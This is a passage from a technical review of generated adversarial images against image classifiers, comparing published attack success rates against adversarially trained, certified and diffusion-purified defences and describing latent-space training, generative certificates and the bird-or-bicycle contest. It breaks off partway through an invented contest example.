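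Wei and colleagues wanted ambiguous images, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary attack produces them. They also had only about six answers per image, so a single careless answer could look like disagreement. Still, the results show that a classifier's gradient can change what people see even when a diffusion model keeps the image looking like a digit. The classifier's uncertainty also correlated poorly with human disagreement. For one network, VGG, the correlation was 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 only after the researchers trained the network on people's answers.

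None of these studies showed people adversarially guided diffusion images and asked whether they were real photographs. That experiment still seems to be missing.

### Whether the image has to pass as a photograph

Song's definition only requires that people can label the image, which is the right standard for many threats. A driver needs to be able to read a stop sign, regardless of who made it. Someone who sneaks a banned picture past a filter needs viewers to recognise the content, even if the picture is obviously synthetic. But a forged photograph sent to an insurer must also look real, because the attack fails if the claims handler becomes suspicious.

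A misclassified image only has to be recognisable to prove that a classifier has a fault. Realism matters for judging whether the fault will affect ordinary use. If a classifier gets burgers wrong only when they look like plastic, the fault may never appear in practice. Even a realistic image doesn't prove that it will, so a more direct check is to test the classifier on real photographs of the same kind of scene, as Wiles and colleagues did.

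If the images must look real, a tester could adapt SCOOTER by showing participants photographs, unguided images and guided images made from the same noise and prompts. The gap in perceived realism between photographs and unguided images measures the generator's flaws, and the gap between unguided and guided images measures the damage done by the attack. A one-sided test is enough for the second gap, since the tester only needs to check whether the attack made the images look less real. A separate group should label the images first, so that a realistic image of the wrong object isn't counted as a success.

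## Results against adversarially trained, certified and purified classifiers

Adversarial training, certification and purification are all designed to stop small changes to an existing image from causing an error. Generated images fool classifiers with each of these defences, but the published success rates are hard to compare and are often reported without a label check or a baseline.

### What a certificate covers

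A certificate is a proof about one labelled image. Take the MNIST classifier that Kolter and Wong published in 2017, and write $s_j$ for its raw score for digit $j$. For a test digit $x$ with correct label $y$, the certificate proves that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1}\left[s_y(x+\delta) - s_j(x+\delta)\right] > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne y.$$

The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so the method computes a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, no change within the limit can cause an error, and the digit is certified. If it is negative, an attack may or may not exist. The share of digits without a certificate is therefore an upper limit on an attacker's success rate. For this classifier the share is 5.8%, including the 1.8% of digits that it gets wrong without any attack.

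Song and colleagues ran their GAN search against the same classifier, and people confirmed that 88.8% of the misclassified images showed the intended digit. For a certified classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues, the upper limit was 35.0%, and people confirmed 86.6% of the misclassified images.

Neither result contradicts the proofs. A certificate covers a generated digit only if each of its 784 pixels is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in a single certified digit. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, ten times the limit, so hardly any generated digits qualify. A new certificate computed for the generated image would prove only that small changes to the image leave the classifier's answer the same, even if that answer is wrong.

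The 5.8% and 88.8% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of ordinary digits and the second is a share of misclassified images. The results do show many valid errors outside the certified region. An attacker can also leave that region without a generator, by running PGD with a perturbation limit above 0.1.

In Song and colleagues' transfer test, which used an adversarially trained network as the surrogate, certified classifiers did worse than undefended networks. Without added pixel noise, two undefended networks classified 95.1% and 92.7% of the confirmed images correctly, compared with 84.3% and 77.1% for the certified classifiers. The certified classifiers were also less accurate on ordinary digits, at 98.2% and 95.8% compared with over 99%, but that explains only part of the gap.

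### Adversarially trained models for digits and faces

Adversarial training comes with no proof, so testers have to measure how well it works. Song and colleagues did so with targeted attacks, making 100 images for each pair of intended class and wrong label. The MNIST target was the network that Mądry and colleagues had published, and the other two were ResNets that Song's team trained. All figures are percentages, and people confirmed the labels of the generated images:

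| Target | Accuracy without attack | PGD success | GAN search | GAN search with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

Song and colleagues warn that the PGD figures are not directly comparable with their own, because any wrong label counted as a success for PGD and its attacks could make only small changes. The denominators also differ, because only PGD's rate includes failed attempts.

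The PGD column is still useful for judging the defences. The MNIST network resists small changes well, but the SVHN network does not, so fooling the SVHN network is weaker evidence that generated images get past a good defence. CelebA has only two classes, so each test uses about 200 images, and the difference between 91.1% and 86.7% could easily be chance.

Dai and colleagues also tested adversarially trained MNIST networks. On LeNet, adversarial training cut PGD's success rate from 99.8% to 25.6%, but AdvDiff's only from 94.2% to 88.6% and the GAN search's only from 88.5% to 79.4%. Nobody checked whether the images behind these rates still showed the intended digit. Images that had changed into a different digit could explain part of the small drops, because a classifier that reads the new digit correctly is counted as fooled, however robust it is. In Dai's user study, such images were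 much more common from the GAN search than from AdvDiff.

### AdvDiff against defended ImageNet classifiers

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and with DiffPure, a purifier that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. The figures are percentages misclassified:

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1 | 56.2 | 22.2 |
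| Song's search on BigGAN | 96.8 | 81.5 | 40.1 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8 | 88.4 | 30.6 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8 | 92.4 | 41.6 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 94.5 | 75.2 |

The AdvDiff user study covered only MNIST, so people checked none of these labels. The paper also gives no error rate for unguided images under either defence, which matters because robust ImageNet classifiers make many mistakes even without an attack. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three adversarially trained ResNet-50s misclassified between 33% and 44% of ordinary photographs, and a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure misclassified 32%.

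The AutoAttack row gives a rough upper bound on the missing baseline, the error rate without an attack. Dai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on clean pictures from the same generator, and an attack should not make a classifier more accurate, so the baseline was probably no higher than 56.2% for the adversarially trained network and 22.2% for DiffPure. The guidance would then account for at least 36 percentage points of targeted AdvDiff's success against the adversarially trained network and 19 against DiffPure. For the untargeted version against DiffPure, it would account for at least 53. Some of those points may still come from flipped labels or damaged pictures, especially for the untargeted version, which had worse image quality.

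The paper's wider claim about defences is weaker. Across eight defences, targeted AdvDiff succeeded 36.8% of the time on average and AutoAttack 30.7%, but AutoAttack did better on three of them. Untargeted AdvDiff averaged 68.9%. One of the eight defences was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It has a certificate covering small Euclidean changes, but targeted AdvDiff fooled it 47.6% of the time and untargeted AdvDiff 82.8%.

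### How DiffPure works

DiffPure partly noises the input and then denoises it:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ well short of pure noise.
2. Mix the input with Gaussian noise, $x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation.
3. Run the diffusion model's sampler from $x_{t^*}$ back to a clean image.
4. Classify the result.

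For CIFAR-10, $t^*$ is about a tenth of the way through the schedule. On Ho's schedule, $\bar\alpha$ is then about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 for pixels between −1 and 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale and shrinks to 0.06, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The sampler then reconstructs a probable image from the noisy one, and the result is unlikely to contain the faint adversarial pattern.

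Visible content survives purification much better. Suppose a 10-by-10-pixel patch is brighter than its surroundings by 0.5. Averaging over its 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.03, while the patch still stands out by 0.47. If the patch resembles something in real photographs, the sampler is unlikely to remove it. When a snowbank makes a classifier call a school bus a snowplow, a successful purifier will return a clean picture of the bus with the snowbank still beside it.

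Nie and colleagues' theory has the same limit. They prove that as the noise level rises, the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart. This is good reason to expect perturbations to fade, but it does not imply that the classifier labels clean images correctly. An image generated from noise has no unperturbed original for the purifier to recover, and if a diffusion model generated it, it may already have high probability under the purifier's model.

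Adding more noise improves DiffPure's accuracy under attack only up to a point. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports results at three noise levels. Raising $t^*$ from 0.2 to 0.3 of the schedule improved accuracy under attack from 40.6% to 48.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about a point. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 41.7% under attack and 61.7% on clean images, because the noise had started to erase the object as well.

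### What survives purification

Collins and colleagues made images against an undefended ResNet-50, passed them through DiffPure and classified them with nine networks. Separating the target from the other eight shows what purification removed. The figures are percentages misclassified, and the averages for the other eight are calculated from the paper's results:

| Attack | Target, before | Target, after | Other eight, before | Other eight, after |
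|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on photographs | 99.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 22.4 |
| NCF (recolouring) | 74.8 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 56.9 |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 99.6 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9 | 42.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9 | 56.3 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3 | 71.3 | 64.3 | 59.2 |

After purification, ResNet-50 got no more of the PGD images wrong than the other eight networks did, so DiffPure seems to have removed the perturbation completely. But it also damaged the photographs. PGD had hardly affected the other eight networks, yet their error rate tripled after purification.

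Plain guidance with random wrong classes follows the same pattern. After purification, the target had the same error rate as the other networks, which supports Collins and colleagues' view that this kind of guidance mostly adds a hidden perturbation. With NatADiff and similar wrong classes, a 12-point difference remained between the target and the others, and all nine still made many errors, as we would expect if visible content caused them.

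But the purifier itself can also cause errors. In the NCF rows, DiffPure nearly doubled the other networks' errors on recoloured photographs. Collins and colleagues suggest that unusual colours are improbable under the diffusion model, so it fails to rebuild the picture. They did not run unattacked images through DiffPure as a control, so it is unknown how much of NatADiff's 71.3% is purification damage.

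Purification also makes wrong labels matter more. Suppose 90 of 100 misclassified images are true errors and 10 have flipped labels. If the purifier corrects 60 of the true errors and none of the flipped images, 40 images still count as successes, and the false share has risen from 10% to 25%. Collins's labelling study did not separate the images that survived DiffPure. A tester should label the surviving images, using the original versions to judge the attack and the purified versions to check for damage from purification.

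In Huang and Tang's test on Inception-v3, DiffPure lowered AdvDiff's success rate from 91.4% to 71.0%, still much higher than the 41.6% for the targeted version in Dai's own test. With DiffPure in place, ScoreAdv succeeded 74.7% of the time. But even PGD succeeded 43.0% of the time, about twice its rate in Collins's test, so the purifier's settings or the error rate without an attack probably differed. Huang and Tang don't describe a label check.

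### Newer purifiers and harder tests

The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). That figure now looks too high. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of diffusion defences. DiffPure adds fresh noise on every run, so a change based on one run's gradient may fail on the next. A better attack combines PGD with "expectation over transformation" (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. *AMRM-Pure* uses 200 PGD steps with 20 runs each, or 4,000 gradient computations through the purifier.

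Direct attacks on ImageNet purifiers can work, but they take a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a PGD attack on a weaker diffusion purifier with nine denoising steps. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics cards. The estimated worst-case accuracy after 100 iterations was 14.1%.

Dai, Wang and colleagues compared several purifiers on CIFAR-10 under both kinds of threat. Two of the researchers had also worked on AdvDiff. The figures are the percentages classified correctly, with pixel changes limited to 8/255 for AutoAttack and PGD with EOT:

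| Purifier | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT | AdvDiff images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.0 | 46.8 | 21.6 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 70.5 | 55.8 | 24.9 |
| MimicDiffusion | 75.5 | 68.2 | 23.2 |
| Dai and Wang's method, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 81.2 | 37.7 |

MimicDiffusion is 21 points better than DiffPure against PGD with EOT but less than 2 points better against AdvDiff, so progress on small perturbations has hardly carried over to generated images. The new method blurs the image, then restores the detail with a diffusion model trained for super-resolution. It does better against both attacks but still misclassifies more than 60% of the AdvDiff images.

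The 81.2% figure needs testing against a stronger attack, because the researchers' code blocked gradients through the blur and their attack used gradients only from the diffusion stage. Blurring is a weighted average, so an attacker could easily write a version that lets gradients through. The researchers also argue that super-resolution is safer because it starts from full noise, where DiffPure's theory places clean and attacked distributions closest together. However, their sampler starts from noise added to the blurred input and uses that input at every step, so the attack can still affect the output.

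The AdvDiff column has a different problem, which is that the paper describes no human check of the labels. DiffPure's accuracy without an attack was 95.4% in this test and 89.2% in the test with ordinary perturbations. The higher figure probably comes from unguided generated images, which would make it the baseline most papers omit. If so, guidance reduced accuracy by 74 points even after purification. But on 32-by-32-pixel images, guidance can change the object as well as the texture. If the tester asked for a dog and guidance produced a clear picture of a cat, no purifier should turn it back into a dog.

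### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can also do the classifying. The method adds noise to the image and asks the model to predict that noise once for each possible label. The label that gives the smallest average error wins:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\right\|^2.$$

If the average error is 0.120 with the label "burger" and 0.124 with "banana", the answer is "burger". A smaller error corresponds to a higher estimated probability of the image given the label and, by Bayes' rule, of the label given the image if all classes are equally common. With 1,000 labels and 50 noise samples per label, a direct implementation runs the network 50,000 times per image.

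*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) builds such a classifier from Stable Diffusion and reports strong results against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 before any extra training. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) certify over 80% of CIFAR-10 images within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 and over 70% within 0.5. Like the MNIST certificates, these certificates cover only the neighbourhood of each certified image.

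*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that generative classifiers make errors similar to people's and rely less on spurious correlations, the kind of shortcut NatADiff is meant to exploit. These classifiers may therefore be more robust to adversarially guided images, but there seems to be no published test of this.

Such a test would need a generator unrelated to the target. Classifier-free guidance pushes an image towards a high probability under the intended label, and a diffusion classifier compares the same kind of probabilities. If one model both generated and classified the images, it would tend to assign the intended class even to images that show something else. Guiding that model towards a wrong answer would also amount to prompting it for the wrong class, so the image's true label would probably flip.

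*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) finds that a small classifier trained on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model is meaningfully robust and takes comparatively little compute to train. Its accuracy, with and without an attack, is still below that of the best adversarially trained networks.

### How the older figures compare with current models

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* notes that the leading classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to small perturbations, still rely on adversarial training. They resist such perturbations much better than the networks Song and Dai attacked, but their training still targets small perturbations, so there is little reason to assume they resist generated images equally well.

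Recent evidence is mixed. NatADiff images made against an ordinary ResNet-50, targeting wrong classes similar to the true one, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 65.3% of the time and an adversarially trained Inception 66.8%. They fooled the undefended ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 72.1% and 68.3% of the time, so adversarial training made little difference. AutoAttack images fooled the two defended networks only 3.9% and 8.8% of the time. However, both defended networks date from 2018, and the November 2026 query attack also fooled adversarially trained networks by editing photographs.

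In Fazlija and colleagues' 2025 study, DiffAttack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 45.2% of photographs, about half the 88.4% in Dai's test of a network of the same type. But Fazlija's team had excluded photographs that the classifier already got wrong, while Dai's team used generated pictures and did not exclude any for this reason.

The older success rates of 80% to 95% are therefore poor predictions for a current model. No study seems to have tested a leading robust classifier on images generated from noise, with people confirming the labels and an unguided baseline passed through the same defence.

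## Hardening and certifying a classifier with a generative model

Adversarial training and certificates designed for small pixel changes offer little protection against generated adversarial images. A defender can run the attacker's latent search during training and add the images it finds to the training data. A defender can also use a generator to define the set of images a certificate covers, or to rebuild each input before classification.

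### Training on images found in latent space

Mądry's adversarial training looks for the worst pixel change to each training image. The latent version looks for the worst change $\zeta$ to the image's latent vector:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\ G(z_i + \zeta),\ y_i\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is a latent vector that reproduces training image $i$, $y_i$ is the image's label, and no latent number may move by more than $\eta$. Each round of training has three steps:

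1. Encode the training images to get their latent vectors.
2. Run PGD on $\zeta$ to raise the loss.
3. Decode the result and adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on it, using the original label.

If the search has drifted into another class by the third step, the original label is wrong and the classifier learns to mislabel the image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, guarded against this by training a separate generator for each class. They allowed each of ten latent numbers to move by up to 0.3 and mixed the resulting images with clean ones in equal parts.

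They tested this on handwritten digits, clothing, faces and a synthetic set called FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Latent training clearly lowered the test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on digits and faded on clothing and faces, where the generators fitted the data less well. With one generator for all the classes, too many images changed class, even after they cut the limit to 0.1, so test error rose slightly above that of ordinary training. They plot these results but don't give exact figures.

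Latent training did not help against pixel attacks. Ordinary adversarial training helped, but on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match normal training's accuracy. When the generator was poor, searching over known transformations such as rotation and scaling worked better than searching its latent space.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to latent changes is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images. The two rose together in their experiments and in Buzhinsky's. But a low test error can't replace a latent attack, because test error only measures how common mistakes are. A classifier could make very few mistakes and still have one near most images, and the attack checks for those nearby mistakes.

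### Combining latent and pixel attacks

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained against both kinds of attack by adding their losses together. They took 76,680 photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, trained StyleGAN on the training portion, and replaced every photograph with the closest picture that StyleGAN could make. They then trained ResNet-50s on these pictures, with limits of 4/255 per pixel value and 0.02 per latent number. The table gives accuracy in percent:

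| Trained on | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD | Fog attack | Original photographs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 19.8 | 71.1 |
| Latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 74.7 |

Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. Training on both kept nearly all the robustness to pixel attacks, and accuracy on unattacked images was about 3 points higher than with clean training. It also did better than pixel training against attacks that neither method had trained on. Accuracy rose by 12 points under the fog attack, which adds fog chosen to fool the classifier, and from 42.0% to 51.4% under a Euclidean-norm attack. The main drawback is the computing time needed for a second search at every update.

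The gain in ordinary accuracy depends on the training method. When Lin and colleagues added latent attacks to TRADES, another form of adversarial training, accuracy without an attack rose from 69.9% to 73.2%, still below the 74.7% for clean training. Accuracy under pixel PGD fell from 46.1% to 42.6%.

Even the best network in the table misclassified 72.5% of images under the latent attack. The paper describes no label check. Its StyleGAN covers all ten classes, an arrangement that reduced accuracy in Stutz's tests. Accuracy rose here, so most of the training images probably kept their class.

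The results in the last column are less impressive than they look because all four networks were trained on StyleGAN's reconstructions. A normally trained classifier would not necessarily score 67.2% on photographs. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on the photographs themselves, which might have scored above 74.7%.

### Proving that a label holds along a latent line

Training does not guarantee that a classifier is robust, and a search that finds no error may have missed one. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) prove statements about every image generated from a straight line between two latent vectors. For example, the line might connect the latent vectors of a face and its mirror image, so that the head appears to turn in the images generated along it.

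The proof traces the line through both networks. A linear layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, can bend the segment only where a value crosses zero. Cutting the segment at those points leaves straight pieces, and the classifier's scores change linearly along each one. The lowest score gap must therefore occur at an end of some piece, so checking the ends is enough.

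Take an invented generator that turns one latent number $t$, running from 0 to 1, into two pixels, $a = \max(0, 2t-1)$ and $b = 1-t$. The classifier computes $h = \max(0, a-b)$, and its score for "5" minus its score for "3" is $3b + 2h - 0.5$. The first pixel bends at $t = 1/2$, and $h$ bends where $a = b$, at $t = 2/3$:

| $t$ | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
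| $b$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $h$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score gap | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The gap changes linearly between neighbouring columns, so it never falls below 0.5, and every image on the segment keeps the label "5".

In a large network, there can be too many pieces to fit in memory. Mirman and colleagues save memory by replacing runs of short pieces with boxes, which record only the range of each value. A box contains the pieces it replaces, so a successful proof remains valid, but it also contains images that the generator never makes. In the example, one box for the whole line would let both pixels be 0, where the gap is −0.5, and the proof would fail. A box for only the first half has $a = 0$ and $b$ between 1/2 and 1, so the gap is at least 1 and the proof still works.

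They applied this to a face generator and a network that detects 40 attributes, such as baldness. For one turning head, they proved that 32 attributes stayed the same at every point on the line. When they added a mustache to another face, 30 stayed the same, and the "no beard" answer held on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. The later version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the method GenProve. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) treats many kinds of visible change as directions in latent space so that one framework can certify robustness to all of them.

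The proof covers only the images the generator produces along one line in its latent space. A real photograph of the same head, turned by the same angle, will almost certainly differ from all of them in some pixels, so the proof does not cover it. As with a pixel certificate, the proof shows that the detector's answer stays constant, but that answer may still be wrong. If the generator drew a beard along with the mustache, the detector should change its answer, and a proof that it never does would show that the detector is wrong on some of the images.

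### Learned perturbation sets

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a generator to describe changes that are hard to write as a formula, such as fog or a new light source. They collect pairs of images, one a changed version of the other, and train a conditional variational autoencoder $g$ to turn the first into the second. The allowed versions of an image $x$ are then

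$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

A useful set should contain a close match for each real changed image and give such images a high probability. The autoencoder's training objective provably bounds the error on both counts, though real autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limit.

For twelve kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, including blur and fog, they trained classifiers in several ways. The worst case is the accuracy after a search through $S(x)$ at the largest radius, $\epsilon = 10.2$:

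| Training data | Clean images (%) | Three new corruptions (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| The corrupted images | 90.6 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from $S(x)$ | 94.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases found in $S(x)$ | 94.6 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Training on random samples achieves about two thirds of its worst-case gain over training on the corrupted images, so a defender might try random samples first. In Stutz's tests, though, random latent changes were no substitute for a search. Wong and Kolter's text overstates the gain by comparing 66% at a radius of 3.9 with 17.8% for training on the corrupted images. Their table gives 37.2% at that radius.

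They also certify classifiers with randomised smoothing, adding the noise to $z$ instead of to the pixels. The certificate covers the images that $g$ makes within a certain latent radius, but it covers a real foggy picture only if $g$ can reproduce that picture exactly. The average distance from a corrupted test image to the closest image $g$ could make was 0.005. If that is a mean squared error on pixels between 0 and 1, the typical difference is 0.07 per value, more than twice the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, so adding a pixel certificate of that size would still not cover a typical corrupted image.

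### Projecting inputs onto a generator's range

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) purifies each input $x$ with a GAN trained on clean images, because such a GAN should be unable to reproduce adversarial noise. The method runs gradient descent from several random latent vectors to minimise $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$, then classifies the best reconstruction, $G(z^*)$. Samangouei et al. expected gradient attacks to be difficult because the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole descent.

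An attacker who searches latent space can avoid that calculation. If the submitted image is itself an output $G(\hat z)$, its reconstruction error at $\hat z$ is zero, so a perfect projection passes it to the classifier unchanged. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) also notes that generated adversarial images may defeat Defense-GAN.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, turned this into an attack on ordinary test digits. For a digit $x$ with label $y$, they look for the latent vector that solves

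$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{j \ne y} s_j\big(G(z) + \sigma u\big) - s_y\big(G(z) + \sigma u\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051,$$

where $s_j$ is the classifier's raw score for digit $j$ and $u$ is a random direction of length 1. Averaging over $u$ favours images that still fool the classifier when the projection returns a slightly different picture.

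Defense-GAN's reported accuracy was 96%. An earlier attack had lowered it to 55%, and the latent search lowered it to 3%. The constraint as printed allows a Euclidean distance of about 4.0, the same as turning 16 black pixels white. A change that large can alter which digit some images show, so a few of the successful attacks may have changed the correct label, but this hardly explains the whole drop.

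PixelDefend purifies an image by moving it towards a more probable one nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) attacked it by approximating the gradient through the purification step, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

Jalal and colleagues then used latent search to train a classifier. They searched for two latent vectors whose images are close together but get different answers from the classifier. Suppose every real image lies within $\eta$ of some generator output, and an attacker moves an image by at most $\epsilon$. The original and attacked images are then at most $\eta$ and $\eta + \epsilon$ from their nearest outputs, so those outputs are at most $2\eta + 2\epsilon$ apart. Training the classifier to give similar answers to all pairs of outputs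 within that distance should therefore protect real images too.

The weakness is that this allowance is large. With $\eta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the two outputs may be 5 apart, far enough for one to show the digit 3 and the other the digit 8. Training then penalizes the classifier for telling them apart. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator could make the classifier "overly defensive".

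On MNIST, combining this search with ordinary adversarial training gave 96.3% accuracy under pixel attacks of Euclidean size 1.5, compared with 91.9% for TRADES. The test used original MNIST digits, so it measures resistance to small changes, not to digits generated from scratch.

### Whether the gains carry over to another generator

An attacker can use a different generator from the defender's. Lin and colleagues attacked through the same StyleGAN they had trained with, and Wong and Kolter searched the same autoencoder, so neither result shows how their classifiers would perform against a different generator. The closest evidence comes from images that nobody optimised to fool the classifier. In Stutz's experiments, training with a learned generator lowered test error on letters drawn by the true FONTS process, and Wong and Kolter's classifiers performed well on three new corruptions.

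Worst-case gains might not carry over to a different generator. Suppose the training images are burgers that guidance has pushed towards "banana", and the generator leaves a faint texture in all of them. The classifier could learn that banana-like features plus this texture mean "burger". It would then do well on images from that generator but fail on images from one that leaves a different texture.

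No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a classifier on adversarially guided diffusion images and then tested it on images from another generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to learn the natural variation in a dataset rather than to create images meant to fool a network.

The missing experiment would compare two classifiers, one trained on guided images from a diffusion model and the other on the same number of unguided images from it, so that any benefit of extra generated data shows up in both. Researchers would then run a new attack on each classifier with the training generator and with an unrelated one, and have people label the results. If guided training lowered confirmed errors from 60% to 20% with the first generator but only from 60% to 50% with the second, three quarters of the gain would be specific to the generator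 used in training.

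## The bird-or-bicycle contest

In the tests described in the last two sections, the researchers chose both the defences and the attacks. In September 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed judging defences through an open contest instead. Anyone could enter a classifier, and anyone else could study its code and weights and submit images to attack it. One confident mistake on a clear image would defeat the classifier. The first classifier to survive for 90 days would win half of a prize pool. The organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks, but there is no public record of the contest itself opening.

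### Why birds and bicycles

The classifier only has to tell birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people can do reliably on any image, that existing networks can do perfectly on an ordinary test set, and that nobody can solve with hand-written rules. If such rules worked, the organisers would have to require entries to use machine learning, and they expected that the best entries would only barely meet whatever definition of machine learning they chose.

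The images come from OpenImages, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Several human reviewers, called taskers, check each image, and at least three check each image from an attacker. For each class, bird and bicycle, a tasker picks one of four answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Taskers should answer "definitely" only if they are also confident that no other tasker would guess the opposite. An image counts only if all its taskers agree that one class is definitely there and the other definitely isn't.

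The object must also fill at least half of the image, lie completely inside the frame with nothing in front of it, and be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a painting. Taskers mark the object's pixels, presumably to check its size. A bicycle's tubes and tyres seldom cover half of a picture, so the organisers probably meant the whole area inside its outline, but they don't specify this in the instructions.

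The contest allows photorealistic renderings. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) lists generative models, photography, 3D software and image editing among the tools an attacker may use. A guided diffusion image would therefore be a legal entry if it could pass for a photograph of a bird or bicycle.

Requiring unanimity makes it hard for an unclear image to count. Suppose each tasker independently has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting an unclear picture. Three taskers would all accept it 0.8% of the time, while a majority of five, the rule Song and colleagues used, would accept it 5.8% of the time. Unanimity also rejects more good images. If each tasker accepts a clear picture 95% of the time, all three accept it 86% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a majority of five. This trade-off is sensible when a single accepted image can end a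 defence's run.

Brown and colleagues also try to show how little of the space of images a pixel limit covers. They take 40,152 ImageNet test images, let each pixel value move by 16 levels out of 255, and estimate the share of all possible images within reach as

$$\frac{40152 \times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}}.$$

The paper gives this as about $10^{-4494}$, but the formula comes to about $10^{-47354}$. Neither number is much use for judging classifiers, because nearly all the images outside the limit are static that nobody could label.

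### How a defence wins or loses

The classifier answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. To enter, it must meet a threshold on a private set of clean images called the eligibility set. The paper states this threshold in three ways: 80% accuracy, abstaining on no more than 20% of the images, and perfect accuracy on 80% of them. A model that answers 850 of 1,000 images and gets them all right passes every version. One that answers all 1,000 with 50 mistakes passes the first two but could fail the third if any of the mistakes is among its 800 most confident answers.

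A new entry must also withstand every adversarial image that attackers have submitted so far, process at least one image per minute on a P100 graphics card, and come with readable code. The organisers publish eligible entries by the end of the following week, but publication alone does not win a prize.

Staking a defence means putting up a small prize for whoever breaks it, which gives people a reason to attack it. A review board stakes the most promising entries every few weeks. A team can also stake its own entry and get the money back if nobody breaks it. Only staked defences can win the large prize.

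Attackers get the model's weights, its training code and the code that runs it. Each team may submit up to ten images a day. Late every Friday, the organisers publish that week's images and pass them to the taskers. If the taskers accept an image, the defender can appeal to the review board, which either asks more taskers or decides for itself. Attackers can also appeal in exceptional cases, but submitting a similar image will usually be easier. Teams that break the same defence in the same week share its prize.

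Here is an invented case:

1. A team enters a classifier that labels 870 of 1,000 eligibility images correctly and abstains on the other 130. It also withstands all the earlier attacks, and the board stakes it.
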